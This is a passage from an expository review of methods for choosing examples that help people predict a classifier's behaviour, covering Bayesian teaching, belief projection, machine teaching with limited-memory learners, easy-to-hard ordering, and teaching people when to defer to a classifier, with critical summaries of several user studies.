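All three differences were statistically significant. The explanations helped people spot errors but also made them doubt correct labels. Overall fidelity rose because there were twice as many errors as correct answers. With an ordinary mix of inputs, it could have fallen. For example, if people reacted the same way to a classifier that was right 90% of the time, their fidelity would fall from 80.0% to 75.4%. The explanations would raise fidelity only if the classifier was wrong on more than about 36% of cases.

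The score of 55.0% is also only five percentage points above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A person who recognised every picture and always bet against the classifier would have scored 67%.

The examples seem to have contributed little to the improvement. Yang, Vong and colleagues compared all the groups that saw examples with all those that didn't and found no significant difference, either when the classifier was right (p = 0.11) or when it was wrong (p = 0.49). The saliency maps multiplied the odds of predicting an error by about 1.5, but cut the odds of predicting a correct label by more than 40%. Since the gain in the main comparison came from predicting errors, it was probably due mostly to the maps.

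When the classifier was right, helpful examples roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with "random" ones (p < 0.0001). The difference was not significant when the classifier was wrong (p = 0.08).

However, the "random" sets in this study were spread evenly over the whole range of predicted helpfulness. About a fifth of them had a P_L below 0.2, so the learner model predicted that they would mislead people badly. All the helpful sets had a P_L above 0.8. The experiment therefore compared helpful sets with a mixture of good, middling and misleading ones, and ordinary random draws might have done better.

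Yang, Folke and Shafto had a good reason for this design. They argue that a proper test of a learner model should include sets that the model predicts will mislead people, because a model that can only predict successes might rate every set as helpful. Predicted helpfulness tracked people's fidelity when the classifier was right, and misleading sets lowered that fidelity. These results support the learner model, but they don't show whether Bayesian teaching works better than ordinary random draws.

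A smaller study by Yang, Vong and colleagues did include such draws. It asked 74 people which of two pairs of examples had influenced the classifier more. They chose helpful pairs over unhelpful ones 64% of the time, but over random pairs only 53% of the time. The second preference was small but statistically reliable, and it reflects people's judgements about the examples rather than how much they learned from them.

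### Belief projection

Yang, Vong and colleagues attribute the poor performance on errors to "belief projection", people's tendency to expect the classifier to agree with them. Someone who always expected agreement and never misread a picture would predict the classifier's label every time it was right and never when it was wrong, for an overall fidelity of 33% in this experiment. The group without explanations came closer to this pattern than to guessing or to understanding the classifier perfectly.

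Familiarity with the categories provides a further test of whether people project their own beliefs onto the classifier. If they do, familiarity should help them when the classifier is right and hurt them when it is wrong. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, but fewer can tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier. Seven raters judged how familiar each pair of categories was, and both effects appeared clearly.

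Saliency maps and examples both weakened the influence of familiarity. A map can show that the classifier relied mostly on the weathervane and little on the barn, which gives people a reason to expect an error. Examples were most useful when the categories were unfamiliar and the classifier was right. Someone who doesn't know the two terriers can learn from four photographs how to tell them apart, and will then often give the same answer as the classifier. In such cases the examples improve the learner's predictions of the classifier mainly by teaching the categories.

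The formula for P_L has no place for belief projection. It treats both labels as equally likely until the learner sees the examples. Suppose that a person looks at the barn and is 95% sure that the classifier will say "barn". A set with a P_L of 0.8 favours "flagpole" by four to one. Combining this with the person's starting belief gives

(0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.17

so they should still answer "barn", even if the examples work exactly as intended. This may be why helpful examples did so little for errors. A better learner model would start from what people predict without any explanation, which the group without explanations had already measured for each kind of trial.

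Belief projection also limits what an experiment can detect. Yang, Folke and Shafto note that an explanation can't have a measurable benefit if the learner already believes the right answer. Learners therefore have little to learn from explanations of the classifier's correct labels for familiar pictures.

### Searching through too many sets

In principle, the rule requires scoring every candidate set. This was easy for the faces, because the largest category had 95 photographs and so only 138,415 possible sets of three. For the ImageNet photographs, choosing two examples from each of two categories gave around 10¹¹ possible sets per trial. Choosing ten cases from a pool of 10,000 would give about 3 × 10³³.

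Yang, Vong and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs from each category and combined them into a million sets to score. They report that these sets usually covered the whole range of helpfulness, which was all the experiment needed. Someone who wants the best set probably loses little by sampling this way. The chance that 1,000 random pairs include at least one of the best 1% is over 99.99%, though it falls to 63% for the best 0.1%.

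A full search would also have been feasible in this case. P_L is highest when f(named) is as large as possible and f(alternative) is as small as possible, and each depends on only one of the two pairs. The teacher can therefore find the best pair in each category separately. With 1,000 photographs per category, the teacher would score about 500,000 pairs per category, or a million in all, to find the best of 10¹¹ sets.

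This shortcut fails when the examples depend on one another, as when a set has to cover several kinds of baseball photograph. Yang and Shafto suggest using the kind of random search that Bayes-TrEx uses to find ambiguous images. This search can draw sets in proportion to P_T without calculating the sum of all the scores. The sum is also unnecessary if the aim is only to find the best set, since it is the same for every set.

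### A learner who sees what the classifier sees

In both image experiments, the simulated learner used the classifier's embedding and its figures for how much each category varies, so it responds to the same features as the classifier. If the classifier detects snow instead of wolves, two snowy photographs are enough to teach the simulated learner the classifier's "wolf" category. A person who saw the same photographs would probably look at the animals.

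Yang, Vong and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that this kind of network is good at predicting the labels people give to pictures. In the group without explanations, people also did better on categories that the classifier found easy, as long as it was right. When it made a mistake in a category that it usually got right, people and the network diverged. Predicted helpfulness had no relation to people's fidelity on the classifier's errors (p = 0.89). So the learner model works when people and the classifier already agree, but not when the classifier is wrong, which is when people most need an explanation.

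A wrong learner model does most harm if the teacher always shows the highest-scoring set. Yang, Folke and Shafto recommend drawing sets at random with the probabilities P_T, which they expect to do better on average when the model may be wrong. In the worked example, suppose the learner's prior is firmer than the teacher thinks, as firm as if they had already seen one case at 0. The pair (2, 3) then leads to an estimate of (0 + 2 + 3)/3 = 1.67, which is 0.73 below the target. Drawing pairs at random with the probabilities in the table would give an average error of 0.63. But if the teacher's model is right, always showing (2, 3) gives an error of only 0.18, compared with 0.49 for random drawing. In this example, random drawing reduces the error by 0.10 if the model is wrong but increases it by 0.31 if the model is right, so it would be better to find out what the learner believes.

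### Fitting the learner model to the person

Yang, Folke and Shafto suggest separate learner models for different groups of users, such as engineers and clinicians. In *I-CEE*, Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) go further and fit a model to each person. They criticise Bayesian teaching for assuming that the same examples suit everyone.

I-CEE first identifies concepts that the classifier uses internally, such as a colour or a shape. It then asks the person to label some images and estimates from the answers how much the person relies on each concept. Finally, it selects the images whose saliency maps most change the modelled person's confidence in the classifier's label. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people learn most from correcting mistakes they made confidently.

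Rong and colleagues compared I-CEE with Bayesian teaching in an experiment with 100 people, 50 for each method. Participants studied 20 photographs with saliency maps, then predicted the classifier's label for 15 new ones. They did this for four kinds of traffic sign and four species of bird. I-CEE raised fidelity by 11.5% compared with Bayesian teaching for the signs (p = 0.007), but the methods did not differ significantly overall for the birds. On the six bird photographs that the classifier got wrong, the I-CEE group scored 46.3% and the Bayesian teaching group 40.3%. Rong and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, which is only about 1.5 standard errors even if every answer counts as independent.

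The experiment didn't test personal learner models. Rong and colleagues chose the examples beforehand for a simulated user who could distinguish only two of the four categories, then had all participants study two categories first so that they would think like this user. The result suggests that knowing what a learner is missing helps, but not that I-CEE can discover this for each person. The study also had no group that saw random examples. In simulations on a third set of images, two simpler selection methods did better than I-CEE.

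Another way to learn about a person's beliefs is to watch what they do. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) uses a task in which a learner finds a route through a network of points without knowing all the connections. The Bayesian teacher infers from the route which connections the learner knows, then reveals the connection that should help most. The study compares this teacher with simpler ones that follow rules of thumb or ignore the learner's route, to see which best describes how language models teach. A teacher could apply the same idea to a classifier by having a person predict a few labels, inferring from the mistakes what the person believes about the classifier, and choosing examples accordingly.

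A language model can also serve as the learner. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) prompts the model to act as a study participant. The model reads cases described by five features, each paired with a version that has the opposite label, and then predicts the label of a new case. This makes it easy to try out many teaching sets before showing any to people. But, as with the simulated learner for the ImageNet photographs, researchers should check that the model makes the mistakes people make, especially on cases the classifier gets wrong.

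## How far from the boundary the cases should lie, and in what order

Bayesian teaching scores a set of cases by what a modelled learner would believe after seeing it. The closely related method of machine teaching scores the set by the mistakes the learner would then make and by how much work the set takes to teach. For a perfect learner, the shortest lesson consists of cases right at the decision boundary. But in two experiments, people who studied such cases did worse than people who studied random ones, so anyone choosing cases should consider both their distance from the boundary and their order.

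### The shortest lesson for a perfect learner

Machine teaching looks for the teaching set D with the smallest value of

loss(D) + effort(D)

The loss is the share of new inputs that the learner would get wrong after studying D. The effort is whatever the teacher wants to keep low, usually the number of cases. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) also describes a version that sets a limit on effort, and says the approach can help a teacher who knows everything about how a model behaves but can't express it as a set of parameters. Someone explaining a neural network is in a similar position, because they can get its label for any input but can't write down its rule.

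With the single-threshold classifier, a learner who has seen twenty random cases is wrong on about 2.4% of new inputs. If we add a penalty of 0.1 percentage points for each case, the total is 4.4. Showing two cases at equal distances on either side of the threshold reduces the total to 0.2, because a learner who guesses the midpoint makes no mistakes.

A stricter standard is that only one of the rules the learner is considering should fit all the cases. By the usual definition, given by Khan, Zhu and Mutlu in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), the teaching dimension of a rule is the size of the smallest set of cases that only that rule fits. The teaching dimension of a collection of rules is the largest teaching dimension of any rule in it.

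Suppose 31 photographs lie in a row and the classifier labels everything to the right of some point positive. There are 32 possible rules, counting the two that give every photograph the same label. Showing the two photographs next to the true threshold, one on each side, leaves only one possible rule, whereas showing the two at the ends of the row excludes only two of the 32. The teaching dimension of these rules is therefore 2, and the best pair to show is the one at the boundary.

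This result assumes a learner who remembers every case perfectly and already knows which feature the threshold is on.

### A learner with a limited memory

The generalized context model is a mathematical version of the exemplar account of categories, in which people store individual cases and compare new ones with them. The model gives the probability that the learner labels a new case x positive as

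p(positive | x) = (b + S₊)^γ / ((b + S₊)^γ + (b + S₋)^γ)

S₊ and S₋ are the total similarities of x to the stored positive and negative cases, respectively. The similarity between two cases at distance d is exp(−c × d), so it falls faster with distance when c is larger. The number b represents irrelevant memories that come to mind whatever x is.

The exponent γ stands for memory capacity. The formula gives the same answers, on average, as a learner who recalls stored cases one at a time and responds once one category is ahead by γ. If γ is small, a few unlucky recalls can decide the answer. If γ is large, the learner recalls so many cases that the category with the greater total similarity almost always wins.

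In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014), Patil, Zhu and colleagues used this model to design teaching sets. The task was to sort lines into two categories by length, on a scale from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5. Fitting the model to data from an earlier experiment gave b = 5.066, c = 2.964 and γ = 4.798. For comparison, they used a high-capacity learner with γ = 47.98.

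The formula shows what goes wrong with boundary cases. Suppose one learner has seen ten lines at 0.435 and ten at 0.565, and another has seen ten at 0.2 and ten at 0.8. With γ = 4.798, they put a new line on the correct side of the boundary with these probabilities:

| New line | After cases at 0.435 and 0.565 | After cases at 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
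| 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The longest possible line is almost as similar to the cases at 0.435 as to those at 0.565, so a learner who recalls only a few of them often gets it wrong. The high-capacity learner detects even this small difference and is right over 99% of the time in all six situations.

Patil and colleagues had the computer search for the best set of 20 lines for each learner. For the limited learner, it put the lines of each category in a clump far from the boundary. For the high-capacity learner, many sets were equally good, including near clumps and lines spread evenly over the scale. The predicted errors were as follows:

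| Learner | Far clumps | Spread out | Near clumps | Random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | 0.245 | 0.261 | 0.397 | 0.332 |
| High capacity | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.262 |

No learner could get below 0.216, because the true categories overlapped. A line slightly longer than 0.5 was only somewhat more likely to belong to the "long" category than to the other.

### The test on 600 people

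Patil and colleagues then tested the four kinds of set on 600 online workers. Each worker saw 20 lines, one at a time and in random order, and was told after each answer whether it was correct. The workers then classified 60 lines, evenly spaced over the whole scale, without feedback.

The groups that had seen far clumps or spread-out lines did significantly better than the group that had seen random lines, and the group that had seen near clumps did significantly worse. The workers could see the 52-pixel difference between the near lines, since 97% of them picked the longer one when both appeared side by side at the end. Their trouble seems to have come from comparing a line on the screen with lines they remembered.

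This pattern fits the limited learner much better than the high-capacity one. The results don't support Patil and colleagues' further conclusion that people learn best from the sets designed for the limited learner. The far clumps, designed for that learner, did no better than the spread-out lines designed for the high-capacity one (p ≈ 0.42). The model had predicted a gap of only 1.6 percentage points between them, which would be hard to detect. The experiment is good evidence against near clumps but doesn't show that far clumps are best.

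The limited model also predicted individuals' performance, though only weakly. Each of the 150 people in the random group saw a different set of lines, and the error the model predicted for a set correlated with the person's actual error at r = 0.27. That accounts for about 7% of the variation in error between people, compared with 4% for the high-capacity model.

Patil and colleagues drew the random group's labels by chance, so two nearly identical lines could get opposite labels, whereas every line in the designed sets got its more probable label. People learning a classifier from examples wouldn't have this handicap, because a classifier normally gives the same input the same label every time. Random lines with consistent labels would look like a less regular version of the spread-out set, and people might have learned nearly as well from them.

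The experiment built on Giguère and Love's *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval* (2013). They argued that people who decide by recalling a few relevant memories cannot reach the best possible score on uncertain outcomes, such as who will win a baseball game, however long they train. They also found that people do better on a realistic test if they train on an idealised version of the categories instead of the real one. According to Patil and colleagues, people benefited from less variety within each category, items farther from the boundary and cleaner feedback. In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) trained one group only on mammograms that an earlier study had found relatively unambiguous, and report that this improved classification.

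### Why teachers start with clear cases

There is another reason, besides limited memory, to avoid the boundary at first. Khan and colleagues asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable and labelled each "graspable" or "not graspable". They then held up photographs for the robot one by one, using as few as they thought necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but the participants didn't know this.

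Nobody started at the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with another object. Fourteen showed a graspable and a non-graspable object early on, then generally moved from the extremes towards the boundary. Another fourteen moved along the ruler in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects. On average they used about eight photographs, although two would have been enough according to the theory. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples.

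Khan and colleagues explain this by supposing that the teachers expected the robot to notice many features of each object. In their model, every case has d features with values between 0 and 1, but only one feature determines the label, with a threshold at ½. The learner considers rules that put a threshold on any single feature, and picks at random among those that fit the cases seen so far.

The teacher shows a positive case with value a on the relevant feature and a negative case with value b. The correct kind of rule can then have its threshold anywhere between b and a. But the two cases also differ on irrelevant features, and a threshold in any of those gaps fits them equally well. A rule of this kind is right only half the time. If the gaps on the irrelevant features add up to c, the learner's expected error is

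((½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

and it is lowest when

a = (1 + √(c² + 2c) − c) / 2 and b = 1 − a

If there are no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the best pair is at the boundary. With ten features, c is 3 on average and the best values are 0.94 and 0.06, close to the extremes. A boundary pair would leave the learner with only misleading rules and a 50% error. The best pair reduces the error only to 44%, so the learner needs more cases.

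Each further case makes it less likely that an irrelevant feature still fits all the labels by coincidence. The average c for ten features falls from 3 after two cases to 0.6 after four and 0.13 after six. Putting these averages into the formula gives the best positive case in each successive pair:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the positive case | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

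The best teacher therefore starts with clear cases and gets close to the boundary by the fifth pair. This is a mathematical argument for ordering cases from easy to hard, which researchers call curriculum learning.

The argument assumes that the teacher ignores the irrelevant features, so their values vary at random. If the teacher finds two cases that match on all of these features, as in Winston's near misses, then c is 0 and the best pair is at the boundary from the start.

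### Experiments on easy-to-hard order

Basu and Christensen (2013), in *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, taught people to tell safe mushrooms from poisonous ones. The mushrooms were computer drawings that varied in the width and height of the stem and cap. A randomly chosen linear boundary in these four dimensions determined the labels, so participants were in effect learning to predict a linear classifier.

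A pilot experiment with three dimensions compared random mushrooms with those closest to the boundary. People scored 71.7% after seeing random cases and 53.6% after seeing boundary cases, barely better than guessing (p = 0.001). They also complained bitterly that the boundary cases were frustrating and confusing.

Basu and Christensen therefore left boundary cases out of the main experiment and tried three other aids. One was a coloured square that showed how difficult each case was, from green for easy to red for hard. Another was easy-to-hard order, with a limit on difficulty that rose steadily until the 20th of the 30 training cases. They calculated difficulty from the distance to the boundary, so the easiest mushrooms were the farthest away.

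The last was a "coverage model", which estimated what each person had mastered. It assigned 1 to each mushroom the person had labelled correctly, 0 to each one they had labelled wrongly, and 0.5 to each of a hundred random mushrooms they hadn't seen. The program smoothed these values over similar mushrooms and drew new cases mainly from the areas where its estimate was low.

Fifty-four people finished the experiment, out of 90 who signed up. Each learned one boundary from random cases and another with one combination of aids, and took a test of 20 new mushrooms each time. Past cases stayed on the screen for reference. The scores changed as follows compared with random cases:

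| Aids | Participants | Change in percentage points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty marker | 13 | −9 | 0.12 |
| Coverage model | 14 | −5 | 0.43 |
| Marker and easy-to-hard order | 16 | +8 | 0.08 |
| Marker, easy-to-hard order and coverage model | 11 | +12 | 0.007 |

With all three aids, people's average score rose from 61% to 73%. This improvement would still be statistically significant after correcting for the four comparisons, but it is based on only eleven people. The improvement from easy-to-hard order without the coverage model is not significant at the usual threshold.

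The coverage model probably failed when used alone because it chose too many hard cases. The people who used it did worse than before on the easiest test mushrooms, which suggests they hadn't grasped the basic rule. The limit on difficulty prevented this. Nobody tested the order without the marker, so the effect of the order alone is unknown. The marker seems to have done more harm than good when it was the only help people had.

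It's also unclear how much the order itself mattered. Raising the limit on difficulty during training changes which cases people see as well as when they see them, and the group with all three aids saw more easy mushrooms than it would have at random. Showing another group the same 30 mushrooms in a shuffled order would separate the two effects.

Moving towards the boundary quickly can work when cases vary in only one feature. Basu and Christensen describe an experiment by Castro and colleagues (2008) in which people had to locate a boundary in a series of egg shapes that varied along one dimension. The best results came from showing cases that repeatedly halved the range in which the boundary could lie. This method has no equivalent in four dimensions.

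### Adapting the sequence to each learner

*Becoming the Expert* (Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow, 2015) tested adaptive teaching on four collections of real photographs, which showed Chinese characters, butterflies, sea-floor animals and leaves. Each collection had three to five categories that most people would find unfamiliar.

The program shows an image, the person names its category, and the program then reveals the answer. It assumes that the person would give similar images similar labels, so each response, right or wrong, changes its estimate of how they would label the others. For each candidate image, the program calculates how much its estimate of the person's errors on the remaining images would fall if they labelled the candidate correctly. It shows the image with the largest reduction next. The sequence tends to begin in crowded parts of the collection, where one image resembles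 many others, and to move towards the boundaries between categories as the person improves.

Between 25 and 35 people took part for each combination of method and collection. They saw three teaching images per category, then took a test with ten new ones per category:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Adapted to the person's answers | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.67 |
| Always the image the person would probably get most wrong | 0.66 |
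| The same algorithm with a fixed sequence | 0.64 |
| One central image per category, shown repeatedly | 0.58 |

The adaptive method beat random images by six points (p = 0.014) and the fixed sequence by nine (p < 0.0001). Johns and colleagues planned the fixed sequence for an imaginary student who labels every image correctly, so it couldn't return to a category that a real person kept getting wrong. Adapting to people's mistakes therefore seems to have mattered more than the selection rule. Always choosing the image with the worst predicted answer selected unusual images that taught people little about the other images.

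On the leaves, the adaptive method did no better than random. Each category was a genus with several species that look different, but people tended to assume that each category had only one typical appearance and to focus on one species. The same problem could arise with other varied categories, such as a classifier's "baseball" category that includes photographs of both games and cards. A caption or a side-by-side display could show the learner that a category contains more than one kind.

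A teacher who can't adapt the sequence automatically can still ask the learner to predict each label before revealing it, and keep a few spare cases of each kind to show when the learner gets that kind wrong.

### Using simple cases and naming irrelevant features

Using simpler examples can also make a lesson easier. A project at the University of Bergen develops mathematical measures of how simple an example is, aiming to match what people find simple. An early result was the master's thesis *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* (2022), an attempt to explain a neural network trained on pictures of letters.

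In the project's later experiments, published in 2023, the network labels a picture positive or negative depending on which letters it contains, whatever their size or rotation. The rule might be "positive if there is an A or a B". The researchers measured an example's complexity by its number of letters, and chose examples by weighing complexity against fidelity. Their model of the learner is biased toward rules with a short logical description. In tests, people found the right rule more often from the chosen examples than from random ones.

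The researchers also varied whether they told participants which letters mattered, which could make a large difference. Suppose, for example, that the pictures can contain the letters A, B, C and D, and the true rule is "A or B". The teacher shows four pictures, each with a different single letter, and labels A and B positive and C and D negative. The rule "neither C nor D" fits these pictures just as well and is about as simple, so the learner has no good reason to prefer the true rule.

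If the teacher says that C and D don't matter, the learner can reject that rule, leaving only "A or B" and "A or B but not both". One more picture, with both A and B, decides between them. Four letters allow 16 pictures and 65,536 rules, and a learner who considers every rule possible has to see all 16 pictures, so the teaching dimension is 16. With two relevant letters there are 16 rules, and the teaching dimension is four.

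This works only if the statement is true. The researchers had themselves defined the rule for the letters, so they knew which ones were irrelevant. For a classifier trained on photographs, someone first has to test the claim, for example by changing the background of many pictures and checking whether the labels stay the same. If a wolf classifier relied on snow, telling people that snow was irrelevant would do more harm than saying nothing.

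Some evidence suggests that people simplify examples when they teach. In an experiment by Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), 151 participants made necklaces to teach someone a set of reusable patterns, and the necklaces were simpler than would be expected. In a theoretical paper, *The Teaching Size*, Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019) proposed measuring a teaching set by the total size of its examples instead of their number. By that measure, four pictures with one letter each have the same total size as a single picture with four letters.

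### From lines to photographs and text

Length was the only feature that mattered for the lines, and participants had little else to look at, so a clump of short lines and a clump of long ones were enough to show what distinguished the categories. But a typical husky and a typical wolf differ in fur, ears, posture and probably background, and the classifier might use any of these.

One condition in the experiment by Johns and colleagues resembled far clumps, but with photographs. People repeatedly saw one central image per category. This condition produced the lowest score, nine points below random images, although people did well on those central images during training. The advantage of tight clumps therefore doesn't seem to carry over to photographs. Clear cases of a photographic category need to vary, so that irrelevant features change from one to the next while the label stays the same.

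The warning against showing only boundary cases seems to carry over better. It held for lines and three-dimensional mushrooms, and if the argument about irrelevant features is right, it should be stronger for photographs, which have many more of them. But none of these experiments tested matched pairs that differ in one respect, shown side by side. A learner who can see both pictures doesn't have to rely on memory, and the matching removes competing explanations, so such pairs may well be useful much earlier than single boundary cases.

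None of these experiments used text. Matched pairs are easier to make for text than for photographs, because someone can change one word of a film review, run the classifier again and keep the pair if the label changes. Moving to the boundary early may therefore work well for text, but this is a guess from the theory.

The experiments also differ from explaining a classifier in what people had to learn. Patil and colleagues and Johns and colleagues taught the true categories. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) notes that machine teaching studies with human students have used tasks with objectively correct answers, such as classifying birds and insects, and concludes that people can learn how a model behaves. But if the model is accurate, people may score well only because they learned to recognise the birds. Basu and Christensen's participants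 did learn an arbitrary rule, but they had no prior beliefs about the invented mushrooms, whereas people who look at a barn already expect the classifier to label it "barn".

### What clear cases hide

Leaving out the cases near the boundary makes a classifier's scores look more clear-cut than they are. If every photograph in the teaching set has a baseball score below 0.1 or above 0.9, the learner cannot know that some photographs score 0.5, or what those photographs look like.

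Clear cases can also mislead a learner about where the boundary is. In the line experiment, the designed sets were symmetrical around the true boundary, so a learner who assumed it was midway between the two groups was right. If a classifier's threshold is at 0.7, clumps at 0.1 and 0.9 would suggest a threshold of 0.5, and the learner would mislabel everything from 0.5 to 0.7. Clumps at 0.5 and 0.9 would avoid this. For photographs, a teacher can use the classifier's scores as a rough guide to choose clear cases from the two categories that lie at similar distances from the boundary.

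The choice also depends on which inputs the learner will face. Patil and colleagues tested people on lines from the whole scale, most of which were far from the boundary. In the calculation with the limited learner, the cases at 0.435 and 0.565 work better than those at 0.2 and 0.8 for new lines within about 0.09 of the boundary, but worse for all the others. A radiologist who will check only faint tumours needs practice on them, even if that lowers her score on the obvious ones.

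Cleaner feedback, in which each item gets its most probable true label, helped people in the earlier experiments. That feedback isn't possible here, because the cases have to show the classifier's own labels.

Ambiguity to people is also different from closeness to the classifier's boundary. The mammogram study removed images that people found hard to judge. Applied to the wolf classifier, that filter would keep a clear photograph of a husky at the edge of a snowfield, because people can easily identify the animal, even if the classifier's score for it is close to 0.5. It might remove a blurred wolf in deep snow that the classifier labels with complete confidence. A teacher who wants to begin with clear cases should therefore check that they are clear to both people and the classifier.

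For most classifiers, it makes sense to begin with varied clear cases from each category, then show matched pairs increasingly close to the boundary, with both members of a pair on the screen together. The teacher should say when the close cases begin and how common they are in ordinary use. If there is time for only a few clear cases, the teacher can at least tell the learner that something is missing, for example by saying "about one photograph in twenty is a close call, and none of those are shown here."

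## Choosing cases that show where the classifier errs

A radiologist who leaves some scans to a classifier needs to know where it is likely to be wrong. Knowing its decision boundary isn't enough, because the classifier can be wrong far from the boundary, and a scan near the boundary may still be safer with the classifier than with her. She has to learn which scans to leave to the classifier and which to judge herself. Teaching her this requires the true labels, the classifier's labels and an estimate of where she makes mistakes.

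### A learner who generalises from nearby cases

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, modelled how people decide whether to rely on a classifier. The modelled person starts with a rule of thumb, such as always relying on it. Each teaching case adds a lesson, either "rely on it" or "judge for yourself", that applies to every input within a certain similarity of the case. Faced with a new input, the person does the following:

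1. Recall the teaching cases whose regions include the input.
2. If there are any, follow the lesson with the greater total similarity to the input.
3. If there are none, fall back on the rule of thumb.

The correct lesson for a case is to rely on the classifier if its expected error there is no larger than the person's own.

Suppose that 20 photographs lie in a row, with similar ones next to each other. The classifier is wrong on numbers 4 to 6 and 16 to 20. The person has a one in five chance of misjudging any photograph, but starts out relying on the classifier for all of them and so makes 8 mistakes. The method tries every photograph with every size of region, and adds the combination that reduces the expected mistakes most. The first choice is a photograph from the larger group of errors, say number 18, with a region from 16 to 20. The person now judges those five without the classifier,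 and the expected mistakes fall to 3 + 5 × 0.2 = 4. The second choice is number 5, with a region from 4 to 6, which reduces the expected mistakes to 1.6.

These choices follow from requiring the same lesson to be correct for every case in a region. Without this requirement, the best first choice would be number 12 with a region from 4 to 20, which leaves only 3.4 expected mistakes. But the person would then distrust the classifier on 17 photographs, including 9 that it classifies correctly. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, with the requirement, teaching with greedily selected examples prevents at least 63% as many mistakes as teaching with the best possible set of the same size.

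A real person decides how far to generalise from a case, so the teacher also shows two contrasting cases to mark the limit of the lesson, much as a pair of unlike neighbours marks the decision boundary. One is just inside the region where the lesson holds and the other is just outside it, where the opposite lesson holds. For photograph 18, these could be photographs 16 and 15.

The method works best with information about where the person errs. In simulations with 30 teaching cases, the simulated person's accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below the best achievable when the method had full information, and 13.5 points below when it lacked information about those errors. With no teaching, the shortfall was 16.7 points. Lacking information about the person's rule of thumb made little difference.

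### What people learned about the errors

In the user study, 150 online workers answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. They could answer each question themselves or press a button to let a simulated AI answer it. The AI was always right on some of the eleven topics and always wrong on the others.

One group of 50 studied nine cases chosen by the method. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, the two contrasting cases and a list of words typical of the region, and then wrote down a lesson. A second group studied cases selected with LIME, a technique that finds the words that most affect a prediction, but saw no contrasting cases or word lists for the regions. A third had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone then took a test of 15 questions, of which the AI could answer 7. The scores measure how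 well the words of each answer matched the correct one, with 100 as the maximum:

| Group | All questions | Answered themselves | Left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases chosen by the method | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Cases selected with LIME | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

The first group did significantly better than the others on the questions they kept for themselves, but they were much worse at choosing which questions to hand over. Their score of 50.7 was within the margin of error of the 46.7 they would have scored by handing over questions at random.

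Half of the first group wrote lessons that named the right topics, compared with 14 of the 50 in the LIME group (p = 0.02). In the first group, workers with accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall and the rest scored 53.5. Careful workers may both write better lessons and answer better, so the difference in scores doesn't show that the lessons helped.

The study also can't show that the choice of cases mattered, because the two taught groups saw different displays and no group saw random cases with the contrasting cases and word lists. Mozannar and colleagues also selected the cases without any information about the workers' errors, although their simulations had shown how valuable that information is.

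### Which errors are worth teaching

Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated AI because the errors of a real one formed only a few small groups. If errors are scattered, no short lesson covers many of them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether a group is worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

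error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

A group with 20 correct answers and 10 of a model's 40 errors has a coverage of 25% and an error ratio of 0.5, so the model is wrong on a third of the group. Stringham and colleagues used an error ratio of 0.5 as their threshold on 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill they require. Five groups exceeded the threshold for the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 37.6% of its errors, and one did for GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. Most of both models' errors therefore fell outside these groups.

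They also asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 questions, before and after teaching them written descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures (p = 0.0009), but there was no control group and the questions were the same both times. On questions about global facts, accuracy rose from 13% to 87%, but on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. People seem to have applied some descriptions too broadly. Contrasting cases are meant to prevent this, but the study didn't use any.

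### Bayesian teaching with doctors

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) used Bayesian teaching with a network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. Every teaching set had four X-rays: a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a miss. The learner model used the same kind of rule as the network but fitted its thresholds to only these four. From 10,000 random sets, the program kept those that would make the learner model nearly certain to give a new X-ray the same label as the network.

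Seven radiology residents and a medical student took part. The network misdiagnosed half of the eight X-rays in the first block, and the participants correctly predicted its diagnosis for an average of 6. Someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and expected the network to agree would have scored 4.

The examples may not explain the doctors' success. Before predicting, the doctors also saw a map of the network's pixel-by-pixel probabilities for the X-ray. The network derives its diagnosis from those same probabilities, so a large bright patch on the map nearly reveals the diagnosis.

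In two further blocks, the doctors saw the network's diagnosis and decided whether to certify it for similar X-rays. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. One block included the examples and the other only the map. There was no reliable difference between the two blocks, but a study with eight doctors could have detected only a large one. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, the doctors gave agreeing with the network as a reason, so they had probably made the same mistake.

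### Examples and saliency maps on unusual photographs

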